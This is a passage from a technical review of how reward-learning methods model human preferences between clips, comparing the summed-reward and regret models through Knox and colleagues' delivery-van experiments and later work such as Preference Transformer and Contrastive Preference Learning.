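$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole task these terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy is the same under both rewards.

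EPIC removes the effect of shaping before it compares two rewards. It replaces each reward with a standard version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of $s'$ raises the first term and lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, and the same happens in reverse for $s$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by training on one function instead of the other, as long as the comparison covers the situations the agent will meet.

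Shaping changes the sum of rewards in a clip but not the best policy. Without discounting, it adds $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ to the sum, so the summed-reward formula can predict different choices for two rewards with a distance of 0. If the potential of each state is its value $V^*$, the shaped reward of each step is the negative of its regret. In the grid, this produces the rewards of 0 and −2 that a network can learn from labelers who judge by regret.

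If such a network's output matches the shaped reward on every transition that the comparison covers, EPIC gives a perfect score, even though the labelers never added up rewards. That score is correct for EPIC's purpose, which is to test whether the learned reward would train the right behaviour, but it doesn't show how the labelers reached their choices. A poor score wouldn't show this either, because too few labels or a badly trained network could produce it.

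Gleave and colleagues suggested two ways to use the distance when nobody knows the true reward, but both could preserve a wrong assumption. A benchmark's designers could learn a reward from a large set of human data and use it in place of the true one. If they learned it with the summed-reward formula, though, any error from that formula would become part of the standard, and a method with a better model of people might be rated worse. Researchers could also learn rewards by several methods and trust those that agree. This works when the methods make different mistakes, but the leading comparison methods of the time all used the same score, so they could agree and share the same error.

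### What comparisons could reveal in principle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much a researcher could learn about a reward function from unlimited data. They describe a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, a researcher cannot tell the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ apart with any amount of data from that source. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy.

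For comparisons, their example of $f$ takes a reward function and ranks all trajectories by return, the discounted sum of rewards. The summed-reward assumption is therefore part of the definition of the data. Results of this kind show how much people's choices reveal about the reward if people compare trajectories by return. They can be mathematically correct whether or not people compare trajectories that way.

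The framework would also work with an $f$ that ranks clips by regret instead of summed reward. Those rankings would reveal different things about the reward function, because potential shaping changes a clip's partial return but not its regret. Skalse and colleagues already used the quantity needed to compute regret, the optimal advantage, in one of their models of demonstrations, where a person picks actions with probabilities that depend exponentially on it. The same paper therefore models people as weighing long-term consequences when they act but summing rewards when they compare clips. The mathematics doesn't require this difference, which follows the established models for each kind of data.

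### A sum with one term

Meanwhile, developers of language models were also learning from human choices. Knox and colleagues list work by Ziegler and co-authors (2019), Ouyang and co-authors (2022) and Bai and co-authors (2022) among the studies that assume summed reward. In this setting a labeler typically sees two responses to the same prompt, and a network gives each complete response a single score. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the responses, the formula becomes

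$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \text{logistic}\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

The sum has only one term, so the choices can't show whether people add up rewards over time. Regret gives the same formula if the task ends with the response, because both responses start from the same prompt. If a network predicted 70% of held-out choices correctly, that figure would be the same under either model, and it would mainly reflect how consistent the labelers are and how well the network judges text.

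Such data could still reveal inconsistent preferences, like cycles. But it would not reveal a problem with the score just because a labeler was thinking about the future. If a labeler preferred a response that asks a clarifying question because it would lead to a better answer later, the network would learn to give clarifying questions a high score.

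## 2022: the assumption compared with human choices

In June 2022, Knox and colleagues released the comparison that earlier work had lacked. They taught people a reward function, showed them pairs of clips for which summed reward and regret predict different choices, and checked which score better predicted what people chose. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of the paper in 2024, and Knox and colleagues made their code, interfaces and human choice data public.

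### A delivery van that earns money

The task was a game on a ten-by-ten grid. A delivery van moves one cell at a time, and the game ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep | −50 |
| A move on ordinary road | −1 |
| A move on brick | −2 |
| A coin on the cell | +1 |
| A roadblock on the cell | −1 |

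A coin stays on its cell after the van drives over it, but its value at best cancels the cost of the road, so the van can't make money by going back and forth. From every cell, the most profitable plan ends at the destination.

The game has no randomness and its grid is small, so a computer can work out the value of every cell and, from those values, the exact regret of any clip under the true reward. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell the best behaviour from anything worse.

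The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. To avoid jargon, the instructions gave the rewards in dollars and set the goal of making the van as profitable as possible. Between instructions, subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two games on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers.

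Afterwards the subjects took a seven-question test about the game. One question asked whether driving into a roadblock is ever a good choice, which it is when the way around costs more. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, and of another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. That left 50 of the 143 participants, with 1,812 choices about 1,245 different pairs of clips.

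The sheep filter is more questionable than the test, because it removes people for giving the kind of answers the study was meant to explain. Both models predict that people avoid sheep, so the filter makes both look better compared with chance. Without analysing the discarded answers, it's hard to know whether the filter helps one model more than the other.

### Pairs that divide the two models

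Each clip showed three moves. The researchers generated every possible clip of this length and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the difference in partial return and the difference in the change in state value. The summed-reward model uses only the difference in partial return, while the regret model adds the two differences.

Suppose clip A earns $1 less than clip B but improves the van's prospects by $3 more. B then has the higher summed reward by $1, but A has the lower regret by $2. Knox and colleagues sampled pairs across a range of combinations of these two differences and deliberately included many for which the two models predict opposite preferences. Within each combination, they also balanced the pairs by whether the clips began in the same cell and whether they reached the end of the game.

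This first round of data collection supplied 1,437 of the choices, or 79%. The researchers ran a second round only because the summed-reward model had learned poorly from the first, and they chose pairs they expected to help it. In some of these pairs, only one clip reached the end of the game, and in others both did but after different numbers of moves.

Oversampling pairs on which the models disagree is the right way to find out which model is closer to the truth, but it let the researchers decide how often the models would disagree. The size of the difference in fit is therefore specific to this set of pairs, and it could be much smaller for the clips an agent produces while it learns.

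### People looked beyond the clip

One of the tests didn't need the logistic rule. If labelers judge clips only by their partial returns, then all pairs with the same difference in partial return should produce the same mix of answers, wherever the clips begin and end. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs in which one clip earned $1 or $2 less than the other. These were the only two differences for which they had more than 30 samples and informative cases in which regret favoured either clip.

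In both groups, people chose the lower-earning clip more often when it did more to improve the van's prospects. The Spearman rank correlation for this relationship, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together, was at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001 in each). This is the study's clearest evidence against the summed-reward assumption, because a choice rule other than the logistic could not explain it.

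The researchers then compared how well each model fit held-out data. They split the data into ten parts, fitted each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested on. Summed reward and regret each had one fitted number, a scaling factor for the rewards, so the arbitrary choice of reward units could not favor either model. A third model, the fitted mix, put separate weights on the start value, the partial return and the end value.

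| Model | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Fitted mix | 0.548 | 57.8% |

To make the losses easier to read, the last column gives $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a geometric average. Summed reward did better than chance, so it has some connection to what people chose. But it achieved only half of the fitted mix's improvement over chance, while regret achieved more than four fifths.

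The researchers give no margin of error for these losses. Over all 1,812 choices, the total loss is about 85 lower for regret than for summed reward. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the choices weren't fully independent, since each subject made about 36 of them.

All three models left a lot unexplained. The "same" answers raise the loss of any model, and many pairs gave people reasons to choose either option. Some of the rest must reflect real differences between the 50 people, which a single formula for everyone can't capture.

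Knox and colleagues also added a fixed chance of a random answer, as in the 2017 system, but fitted its size to the data instead of setting it at 10%. All three losses stayed the same to three decimal places. This may be partly because the filters had already removed many of the people who answered carelessly.

### The fitted mix contradicts both simple models

The mixed model includes summed reward and regret as special cases, so its weights show where people's choices fell between the two. The weights below are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

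| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to human choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The weight on the end value is the clearest problem for summed reward. A dollar the van could still earn after the clip counted for almost as much as a dollar earned on screen. Before scaling, the weights were −0.18 on the start value, 0.34 on summed reward and 0.32 on the end value. In the two grid clips from the first section, where the agent moves two steps toward the goal or two steps away, the end values differ by 4. This gives 0.32 × 4 = 1.28 in favour of the clip that moves toward the goal, which corresponds to about 78% of choices, compared with 50% under summed reward.

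The regret model errs by subtracting all of the start value, when the subjects subtracted only about half. For example, if the van drives perfectly along ordinary road in two clips but is five steps closer to the destination throughout one of them, the partial returns are equal and both regrets are zero, so both simple models predict an even split. The fitted weights give the closer van an advantage of 5 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 0.7, which predicts that people choose it about 67% of the time. People seem to have given some credit for being well placed, whether or not the van had done anything to get there.

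With a weight of 0 on the start value and 1 on the end value, the score would be the bootstrapped return, so the human choices fell about halfway between that score and regret. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people ignore the start value. They called this score expected return and included it when they tested how well each model learns rewards from human choices, and regret did as well as expected return or better.

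The average weight doesn't show how any one person chose. Every subject might have discounted the start by half, or half of them might have ignored it while the other half judged by regret. With about 36 choices per person, it would be difficult to tell these cases apart.

### Good policies from the worse model

The researchers also measured policy return, as earlier studies had. They used each model to learn a reward function from the human choices, then calculated the best policy for that reward function. They scored the policy's return on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

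The first round of choices alone did not determine the constant in the summed-reward model's reward. This led to the policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy was close to optimal. With all the data, the difference almost disappeared. To see how each model did with less data, Knox and colleagues divided the choices at random into equal parts and trained on each part separately.

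| Choices per training set | Result |
|---|---|
| About 180 or more | Both models always near-optimal; regret usually slightly ahead |
| About 90, 36 or 18 | Regret near-optimal more often |

A researcher who had all 1,812 choices and looked only at policy return would have concluded that both models worked. Their losses on those same choices were 0.620 and 0.573, which shows that the model with the loss of 0.573 described the subjects considerably better. Low policy return was just as misleading, because labelers who did add up rewards could also have produced the first-round failure.

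When the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same rules, the two models performed about the same at some training-set sizes. At others, summed reward failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the other model. Flaws in the learned rewards evidently mattered less on the original map, so a team that tested its agents only where it had trained them could easily have missed the difference.

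Knox and colleagues used simulated labelers to test how a mismatch affects learning, generating choices with one model and learning from them with the other. Assuming summed reward when the labelers judged by regret worked better than assuming regret when the labelers added up rewards. This suggests that the summed-reward formula is fairly robust to labelers who don't follow it, though it doesn't show which score people use.

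### How far the result reaches

The study covers one small map, clips of three moves, and a game without chance events. The absence of chance matters because luck can change a clip's summed reward, whereas its regret depends on whether the agent made a good decision.

Knox and colleagues use a simple gamble to show why the difference could matter. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, an error-free labeler who adds up rewards ranks the winning clip above the safe one and the safe one above the losing one, so no number of these rankings can reveal whether the agent should gamble. An error-free labeler who judges by regret prefers both risky clips when the prize is 11 and the safe clip when it is 9.

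That is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but the delivery game couldn't show whether they do. Many people would probably rather watch the van win a bad bet than lose a good one. The researchers acknowledge that the regret model assumes otherwise, and suspect that people can judge either way depending on their training and on how the clips appear on screen.

The same sensitivity to training limits what the result implies about 2017. The subjects in the delivery study had learned to think about the van's total profit and had played the whole game several times, which may have encouraged them to consider what would happen after a clip ended. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw, so their choices might have followed summed reward more closely. The 2022 data can't show whether they did.

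Filtering also narrows the result, because the remaining 50 people were only 35% of those who took part. Of the 85 who passed the test, 35 had chosen a sheep collision at least once, so odd answers were common even among people who knew the rules. The losses were measured on attentive people who understood the task, and either model might fit a typical group of paid labelers less well.

Even when everyone has learned the task's reward, people may judge by a different one. A subject who knows every dollar amount could still use a rule of thumb such as "driving toward the destination is good" and count good moves, which would mean summing something other than the task's reward. The data can't rule this out. The possibility makes little difference to anyone who wants to recover the true reward, because applying the summed-reward formula to this subject's choices would lead to the same kind of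 error.

Another concern is that the team that ran the comparison had also invented one of the competing models, though several features of the study count in its favour. The researchers collected extra data to help the summed-reward model, fitted a scale for each model, and published a mix that beat their own proposal. They also made reward learning harder for the regret model by not giving it any ready-made policy that was optimal under the true reward. The dataset is public, so anybody can check the losses. However, Knox and Hatgis-Kessell also led the follow-up studies of 2023 and 2025, so those aren't independent replications.

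Given these limits, the case against summed reward is stronger than the case for regret. The rank correlations contradict the summed-reward model without assuming any particular alternative, at least for these people and this game. Regret is a better approximation, but the fitted weights show one way it is wrong.

### Could cost have prevented an earlier test?

Knox and colleagues report that their experiments with human subjects cost $2,145. They also say they paid each of the 143 subjects $5, which comes to only $715. The larger figure equals 143 times $15, the hourly rate they were aiming for, so it may be a mistake, or it may include costs that the paper doesn't itemise. Either amount is small for a research group.

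At the higher figure, each usable choice cost about $1.18. Christiano and colleagues had estimated $36 for 5,000 Atari labels, or less than one cent each. Choices for testing a model of people were therefore more than a hundred times as expensive as choices for training an agent, mainly because the researchers taught their subjects, paid them better and excluded most of them. But a test requires far fewer choices than a programme of training runs, and researchers have to collect them only once.

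The equipment was ordinary too, much like that of the earlier online experiments with the virtual dog and with paths around an obstacle. The 2022 team must have spent a lot of time designing the lessons, the comprehension test and the sampling of pairs, which the budget doesn't show. Still, any of the groups that had trained agents from human comparisons could have afforded this, so money doesn't explain the five-year delay.

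### No rival in common use

A better explanation is that researchers had nothing to compare summed reward with. When Knox and colleagues introduced regret as an alternative, they described summed reward as the assumption in nearly all recent research on learning from pairs of fixed-length clips, and cited eight works that used it. A year later, Knox and colleagues still called it the dominant preference model.

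In the delivery game, the standard summed-reward formula looks inadequate only when compared with another formula that predicts the same choices better. If researchers had collected these choices in 2018 and tested only the standard formula, they would have found a loss of 0.620, compared with 0.693 for guessing. They could reasonably have reported that summed reward predicts human choices better than chance, and they might have blamed the remaining loss on careless labelers, as researchers did with the odd answers in Atari.

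Still, regret wasn't a hard idea to think of. It is defined using the values of states and actions, which are basic concepts in reinforcement learning. The dog experiment and the footnote by Jeon and colleagues had both come close to it. The lack of a rival model explains why nobody happened to run the comparison, but it leaves open why nobody looked for a rival.

Part of the answer may be what different groups were working on. In a later talk, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox places the 2022 paper in a line of research on specifying rewards that match what people want. That research also includes studies of badly designed rewards for autonomous vehicles and of the mistakes people make when they design rewards by trial and error. The main question for a group with these interests is whether a learned reward is correct, which a group that wants an agent to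 play Atari no longer needs to ask once the agent plays well.

### The task inside the learning loop

Regret is also much harder to use than summed reward. An algorithm that learns a reward function starts with a guess, checks how well it predicts the choices, adjusts it, and repeats this thousands of times. With summed reward, each check only requires adding up the guessed rewards in every clip. The algorithm needs more to calculate regret, because it must also find the value of the best possible behaviour under the guessed reward. That behaviour may change whenever the guess does, so in principle the algorithm has to solve the whole task again after each adjustment.

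Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation called successor features. For a given policy, they calculated in advance how much of each feature, such as coins or brick, the van would encounter on average from each cell. Multiplying these amounts by the guessed rewards gives the policy's value under any guess, without solving anything again. They did this for a set of policies, 70 on the delivery map, and used the highest value in the set as an estimate of the optimal value.

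The approximation worked on a small grid with a reward made up of six numbers. It was slower than the summed-reward method, and the loss sometimes jumped during training, so the researchers kept the reward function from when the loss was lowest. They left deep reinforcement learning to future work. Using the approximation on an Atari game would first require finding suitable features and a varied set of competent policies, which is a research project in itself. The researchers were optimistic because inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, began with the same difficulty and made great progress on it. They argued that the difficulty did not justify keeping the summed-reward model.

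The computing burden is a weak reason for not testing the sum, though it is a good reason why engineers kept using it. A test uses the true reward, which doesn't change, so researchers solve the task once and then fit a single scaling factor for each model. On a ten-by-ten grid, an ordinary computer could have done this quickly even in 2017.

The burden might still have discouraged a test indirectly. A team that showed people don't add up rewards would have had no practical replacement to offer for robots or Atari games, and its agents were already learning from the formula it would have disproved. That would make the test less attractive to run, but this is a guess about motives that none of these experiments can confirm.

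## 2023 to 2024: why a poor model of choice had still trained good policies

In the delivery study, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, yet engineers had been training capable agents with the summed-reward formula for five years. Knox and colleagues proposed an explanation for this in October 2023 and published a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2024. They argued that if people choose by regret, the standard method still learns something useful, though not a reward function.

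### One fit, two interpretations

Both models of choice give every step of a clip a number, add up the numbers, and apply the logistic rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t \in A} g(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} g(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The function $g$ is the reward in the summed-reward model and the optimal advantage $A^*$ in the regret model. $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The fitting procedure is the same for both models, so if labelers judge by regret, as in the grid example from the first section, the learned $g$ approximates $A^*$, even if the researchers call it a reward.

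Researchers who interpret $g$ as a reward train an agent to collect as much of it as possible over the whole task, while those who interpret it as an advantage can skip that training and have the agent pick the action with the highest $g$ in each state. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily. They wanted to know how much harm it does to treat an advantage as a reward.

### Why the best behaviour stays the same

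If $g$ equals the optimal advantage exactly, the mistake does not change which policies are best. The proof is short:

1. In every state, the best action scores 0 and no action scores more.
2. Since no step scores above 0, no sequence of steps can total more than 0.
3. An agent that always picks an action scoring 0 gets a total of exactly 0, so 0 is the best possible total from every state.
4. The value of an action is its own score plus the best total available afterwards. That second part is always 0, so the value of an action equals its score.
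5. The best actions are therefore those that score 0, and these are also the best actions under the true reward, by the definition of the optimal advantage.

The discount factor also drops out, because in step 4 it multiplies a future total of 0. With an ordinary reward, a different discount factor can change the best policy.

Suppose an agent starts three squares from a goal at the right-hand end of a long corridor, with a true reward of −1 per step. Again, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

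| Route | Steps | Total true reward | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| One step back first | 5 | −5 | −2 |
| Two steps back first | 7 | −7 | −4 |

The two totals differ in every row by 3, the penalty for the shortest route, so they rank the routes in the same order.

This equivalence holds only while the environment stays the same. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* makes the condition explicit by considering whether a learned reward ranks policies correctly under fixed rules for how actions change the state. Suppose a wall blocks the corridor, and a longer way round begins with several steps to the left. An agent with the true reward would take the detour to stop losing a point per step. An agent with the old advantages would keep pushing against the wall, since a step to the right still scores 0 and each step to the left scores −2.

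### A reward that is easier to learn from

In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for every step, good or bad, so an agent has to reach the goal several times before it can tell which steps were wasted. If the advantage is used as the reward, a bad step immediately earns −2. This is the potential shaping described earlier, with each state's value as its potential. Andrew Ng and co-authors had recommended this potential in 1999 because it leaves the agent little to learn.

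Knox and colleagues tested the effect on 100 randomly generated grid tasks. They learned an approximate advantage for each task from 100,000 error-free simulated choices, then trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agents learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. Always choosing the action with the highest approximate advantage, with no further training, worked better than any version of Q-learning they tried.

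An engineer who judged this method by policy return and training speed would therefore have seen no sign of a mistake, because the misinterpreted function would have looked like a particularly good reward function.

### A loop that never ends

A learned advantage always contains errors. One reason is that labelers judge whole clips, and many sets of per-step scores give a clip the same total. *PAWS* (2026), which also models choices with advantages, therefore uses the learned function only on whole segments. Another reason is that comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's score.

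If that constant is large enough, the agent never finishes its task. In the corridor, a loop is one step away from the goal and one step back.

| | Exact advantage | 0.5 added to each step | 1.5 added to each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the goal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Step away from the goal | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| One loop | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent that treats the scores as reward | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal | Paces back and forth forever |
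| Agent that acts greedily | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal |

With 1.5 added to each step's score, walking straight to the goal from three squares away earns 4.5, while pacing for 100 steps earns 50. The greedy agent still walks to the goal because the step toward it still has the higher score.

Knox and colleagues proposed predicting this kind of failure from the loop with the highest total score in a task. An agent that treats the scores as reward will avoid ending the task if that total is positive, and will end it if the total is negative. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids, including 30 where the best policy was to continue forever. The greedy agent and the agent that treated the scores as reward performed differently in only 75 runs. The rule correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of these, and both agents were near-optimal in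 the other two.

The failure is rare in these runs, but it can be severe. On the scale from the delivery study, where an optimal policy scores 1, a policy that never finishes can score −1,000 or even −10,000. Every score below −1 was counted as −1 in the averages so that a few such policies would not dominate them. The averages are therefore a better measure of how often agents fail than of how badly they fail.

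The remedy is to let clips continue after the task has ended. The agent then stays in an absorbing state, which it can't leave and where every step earns 0. When the task ends earlier in one clip than in the other, the constant no longer cancels, which is also why the extra pairs worked in the delivery game.

The researchers tried this on 30 random grids with three-step clips. When they treated the learned function as a reward, including the absorbing state gave significantly better policies at every training-set size above 300 choices (p < 0.0007 with error-free labels). As expected, it made little difference to greedy agents. The highest score in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it, so some tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task remained. In slides for the paper, Knox and colleagues answer "No!" to the question of whether to use the advantage as a reward, but add that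 doing so isn't as bad as they had expected.

### How far this explains the success of 2017

A program that judged clips by regret made all the choices in these experiments. The results show that the summed-reward formula can train good agents even when labelers don't follow it, so an agent's success could have hidden a poor fit between the formula and the labelers' choices. The experiments can't show that this happened in 2017, because nobody knows whether the 2017 contractors judged by regret. If the contractors added up rewards, the agents succeeded simply because the formula was right.

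The 2017 set-up does fit the explanation in one respect. Its episodes all had the same length, so an added constant could not have made agents loop. The 2017 paper's remark that the learned rewards seemed better shaped than the true ones does not support the explanation, because it was about results from simulated labels. The program that produced those labels added up rewards, so regret can't have been the cause.

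Knox and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint that their finding "explains the success of many algorithms" built on the flawed assumption, but in the conference version they wrote only that it "may explain" that success.

Later experiments with human labelers provide some support for this explanation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the summed-reward formula often failed to recover a good reward function from the choices of people trained to add up rewards, and from those of a control group. It did recover good ones from people trained to judge by regret, even though judging that way violates the formula's assumption. The researchers suggest that the advantage result may be the reason. This makes the mechanism more plausible for human choices, but the 2017 contractors had not been trained to judge by regret.

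Knox and colleagues also applied the argument to chatbots. Developers learn a score for a single response and then train the model to maximise it for each response, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this training ignores every later turn, and Knox and colleagues say developers haven't explained why. The training doesn't leave out later turns if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. They offer the advantage reading as a hypothesis about annotators. The training code is the same under both readings, so a chatbot's quality can't show which is correct.

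### A network that weighs the moments of a clip

Two other papers from 2023 replaced the standard score and tried the result on human labels. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two parts of the summed-reward formula: that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. They scored a clip as

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\, \hat{r}_t$$

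where $\hat{r}_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learns both. If all the weights equal 1 and the history makes no difference, this becomes the standard formula.

The researchers labeled the clips themselves, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They scored the trained agents on a scale where 100 is expert performance for the maze and running tasks, and by success rate for the robot arm. They repeated the experiments with a simulated labeler that always preferred the clip with the larger sum of task reward.

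| Tasks | Standard formula, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Standard formula, simulated labels | Preference Transformer, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

In the maze, the transformer gained 29 points on human labels and 24 on simulated ones. The simulated labeler follows the sum exactly, so the standard formula already describes it correctly. Most of the improvement in the maze therefore probably has little to do with how people choose, which weakens the case for a new model of people. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the history to learn a better-shaped reward, which helps in training.

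On Hopper and Walker, the transformer gained 21 points with human labels and almost nothing with simulated ones. That is better evidence that something about the human choices didn't suit the standard formula. But nearly all of the gain came from one of the four datasets, which held Hopper recordings from a partly trained agent. On that dataset, the standard formula averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs.

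Kim and colleagues also counted how often human and simulated labelers agreed, a check the 2017 team could have done. The two disagreed often on all the tasks. In one maze example, the simulated labeler picked the clip where the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over, while the human picked the other clip.

These disagreements show that a simulated labeler is a poor stand-in for a person, as the researchers concluded. But they don't show that people judge clips by something other than summed reward, because the written instructions didn't match the task reward. Labelers had to mark down a Walker that was "about to fall", even if it had travelled further. This rule calls for looking ahead, whereas the 2017 contractors had to judge only what they saw. A labeler could follow it by judging what would happen after the clip, or by adding up a reward that includes a penalty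 for wobbling.

The paper does not report how well the two scores predict held-out human choices, which would have been the natural way to compare them. Even a better fit would not have shown whether summed reward or regret describes those choices better, because the standard network can already learn advantages as its per-step scores. The transformer's extra flexibility instead tests whether any fixed score for each state and action is enough.

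### Learning a policy from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, started from the regret model and removed the reward function altogether. Knox was one of the co-authors. They used a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random. In that setting, the optimal advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

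$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ controls the amount of randomness. Putting this into the regret formula, and leaving out discounting, gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{t \in A} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t \in B} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

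Fitting this formula to the choices trains the policy directly, by making the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones. It also removes the arbitrary constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to every score would change that total.

The main experiments used six robot-arm tasks and clips of 64 steps. With one comparison for every two clips and direct access to the robot's state, the new method beat the earlier methods on five tasks. When learning from camera images, it did about as well as the main rival on most tasks. The new method trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the rival, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

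A program generated all of these labels by estimating regret, so the results are not evidence about how people choose. Nor do they cleanly test what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong score. The main rival learned its function with the summed-reward formula, but from regret labels, so it was learning an approximate advantage. Hejna and colleagues point this out and extend Knox and colleagues' proof to their own setting. The experiments therefore compare two ways of turning much the same information into a policy, and the gains are evidence about optimisation.

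For a smaller experiment, they reused Kim and colleagues' human labels for Hopper and Walker. The scores below are on the same scale as before.

| Dataset | Human choices | Summed reward | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly expert recordings | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, partly expert recordings | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
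| Walker, partly trained agent | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

The regret-based method performed clearly better on one dataset and clearly worse on another. It also learned from the human choices only indirectly. There were so few human choices that the researchers first trained a separate model to predict preferences between whole clips, then used its predictions as additional labels, so the scores also depend on that model.

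Hejna and colleagues suggested that the method failed on the last dataset because its labels may not follow regret. They had learned from Kim and colleagues that a single person had labeled it using rules planned in advance. Their explanation may be right, but they were inferring how someone chose from how well a robot walked. Comparing how well regret and summed reward predicted held-out labels would have been a more direct check.

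The summed-reward column also needs to be read with caution. On the same Hopper dataset, with the same human labels, Kim and colleagues' version of the standard formula scored 11.6 and Hejna and colleagues' version scored 60.2. Differences in implementation and evaluation between the two teams produced this gap of almost 49 points, which is larger than any gap between the three methods in the table.

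## 2025 and 2026: how instructions and displays change what labelers report

The contractors in the 2017 study had to judge only what they saw in a clip, while the subjects in the 2022 study had practised making a van profitable over whole games. Either kind of preparation could have influenced people's answers, but neither study varied it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied it in experiments they released in January 2025 and revised in April 2026. They taught every subject the task's reward, then tried to change how people used it to choose between clips. The results below come from the revised version.

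### What subjects saw, learned and read

Most of the experiments used the delivery game from 2022, with clips of up to three moves. Each experiment had a control group and other groups that the researchers steered toward a particular score, usually summed reward or regret.

The first experiment changed the display. One group saw each clip's summed reward and another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told the subjects to use these numbers. A working system couldn't offer such a display, because the display requires the reward the system is meant to learn. The experiment therefore tested only whether steering is possible.

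In the second experiment, subjects in the summed-reward group learned to calculate a clip's "score so far" and practised using it on other maps, with feedback on their choices. Their lessons warned them against picking a path because the van looked likely to earn more later. The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the summed reward plus the most the van could still earn. Both clips in a pair began in the same cell, so ranking them by this total is the same as ranking them by regret. Each trained group then had to say which path scored higher on the measure it had learned, while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Because the experiment changed both the training and the question, its results combine the two effects.

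In a follow-up, the researchers gave new subjects the same training, then moved them to a game about a spaceship with different rewards.

The third experiment changed only the question. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to steer people toward the sum, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to steer them toward regret. A follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random place. These tunnels make regret differ from another score, the change in expected return, because only the latter includes luck. The question for this score was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

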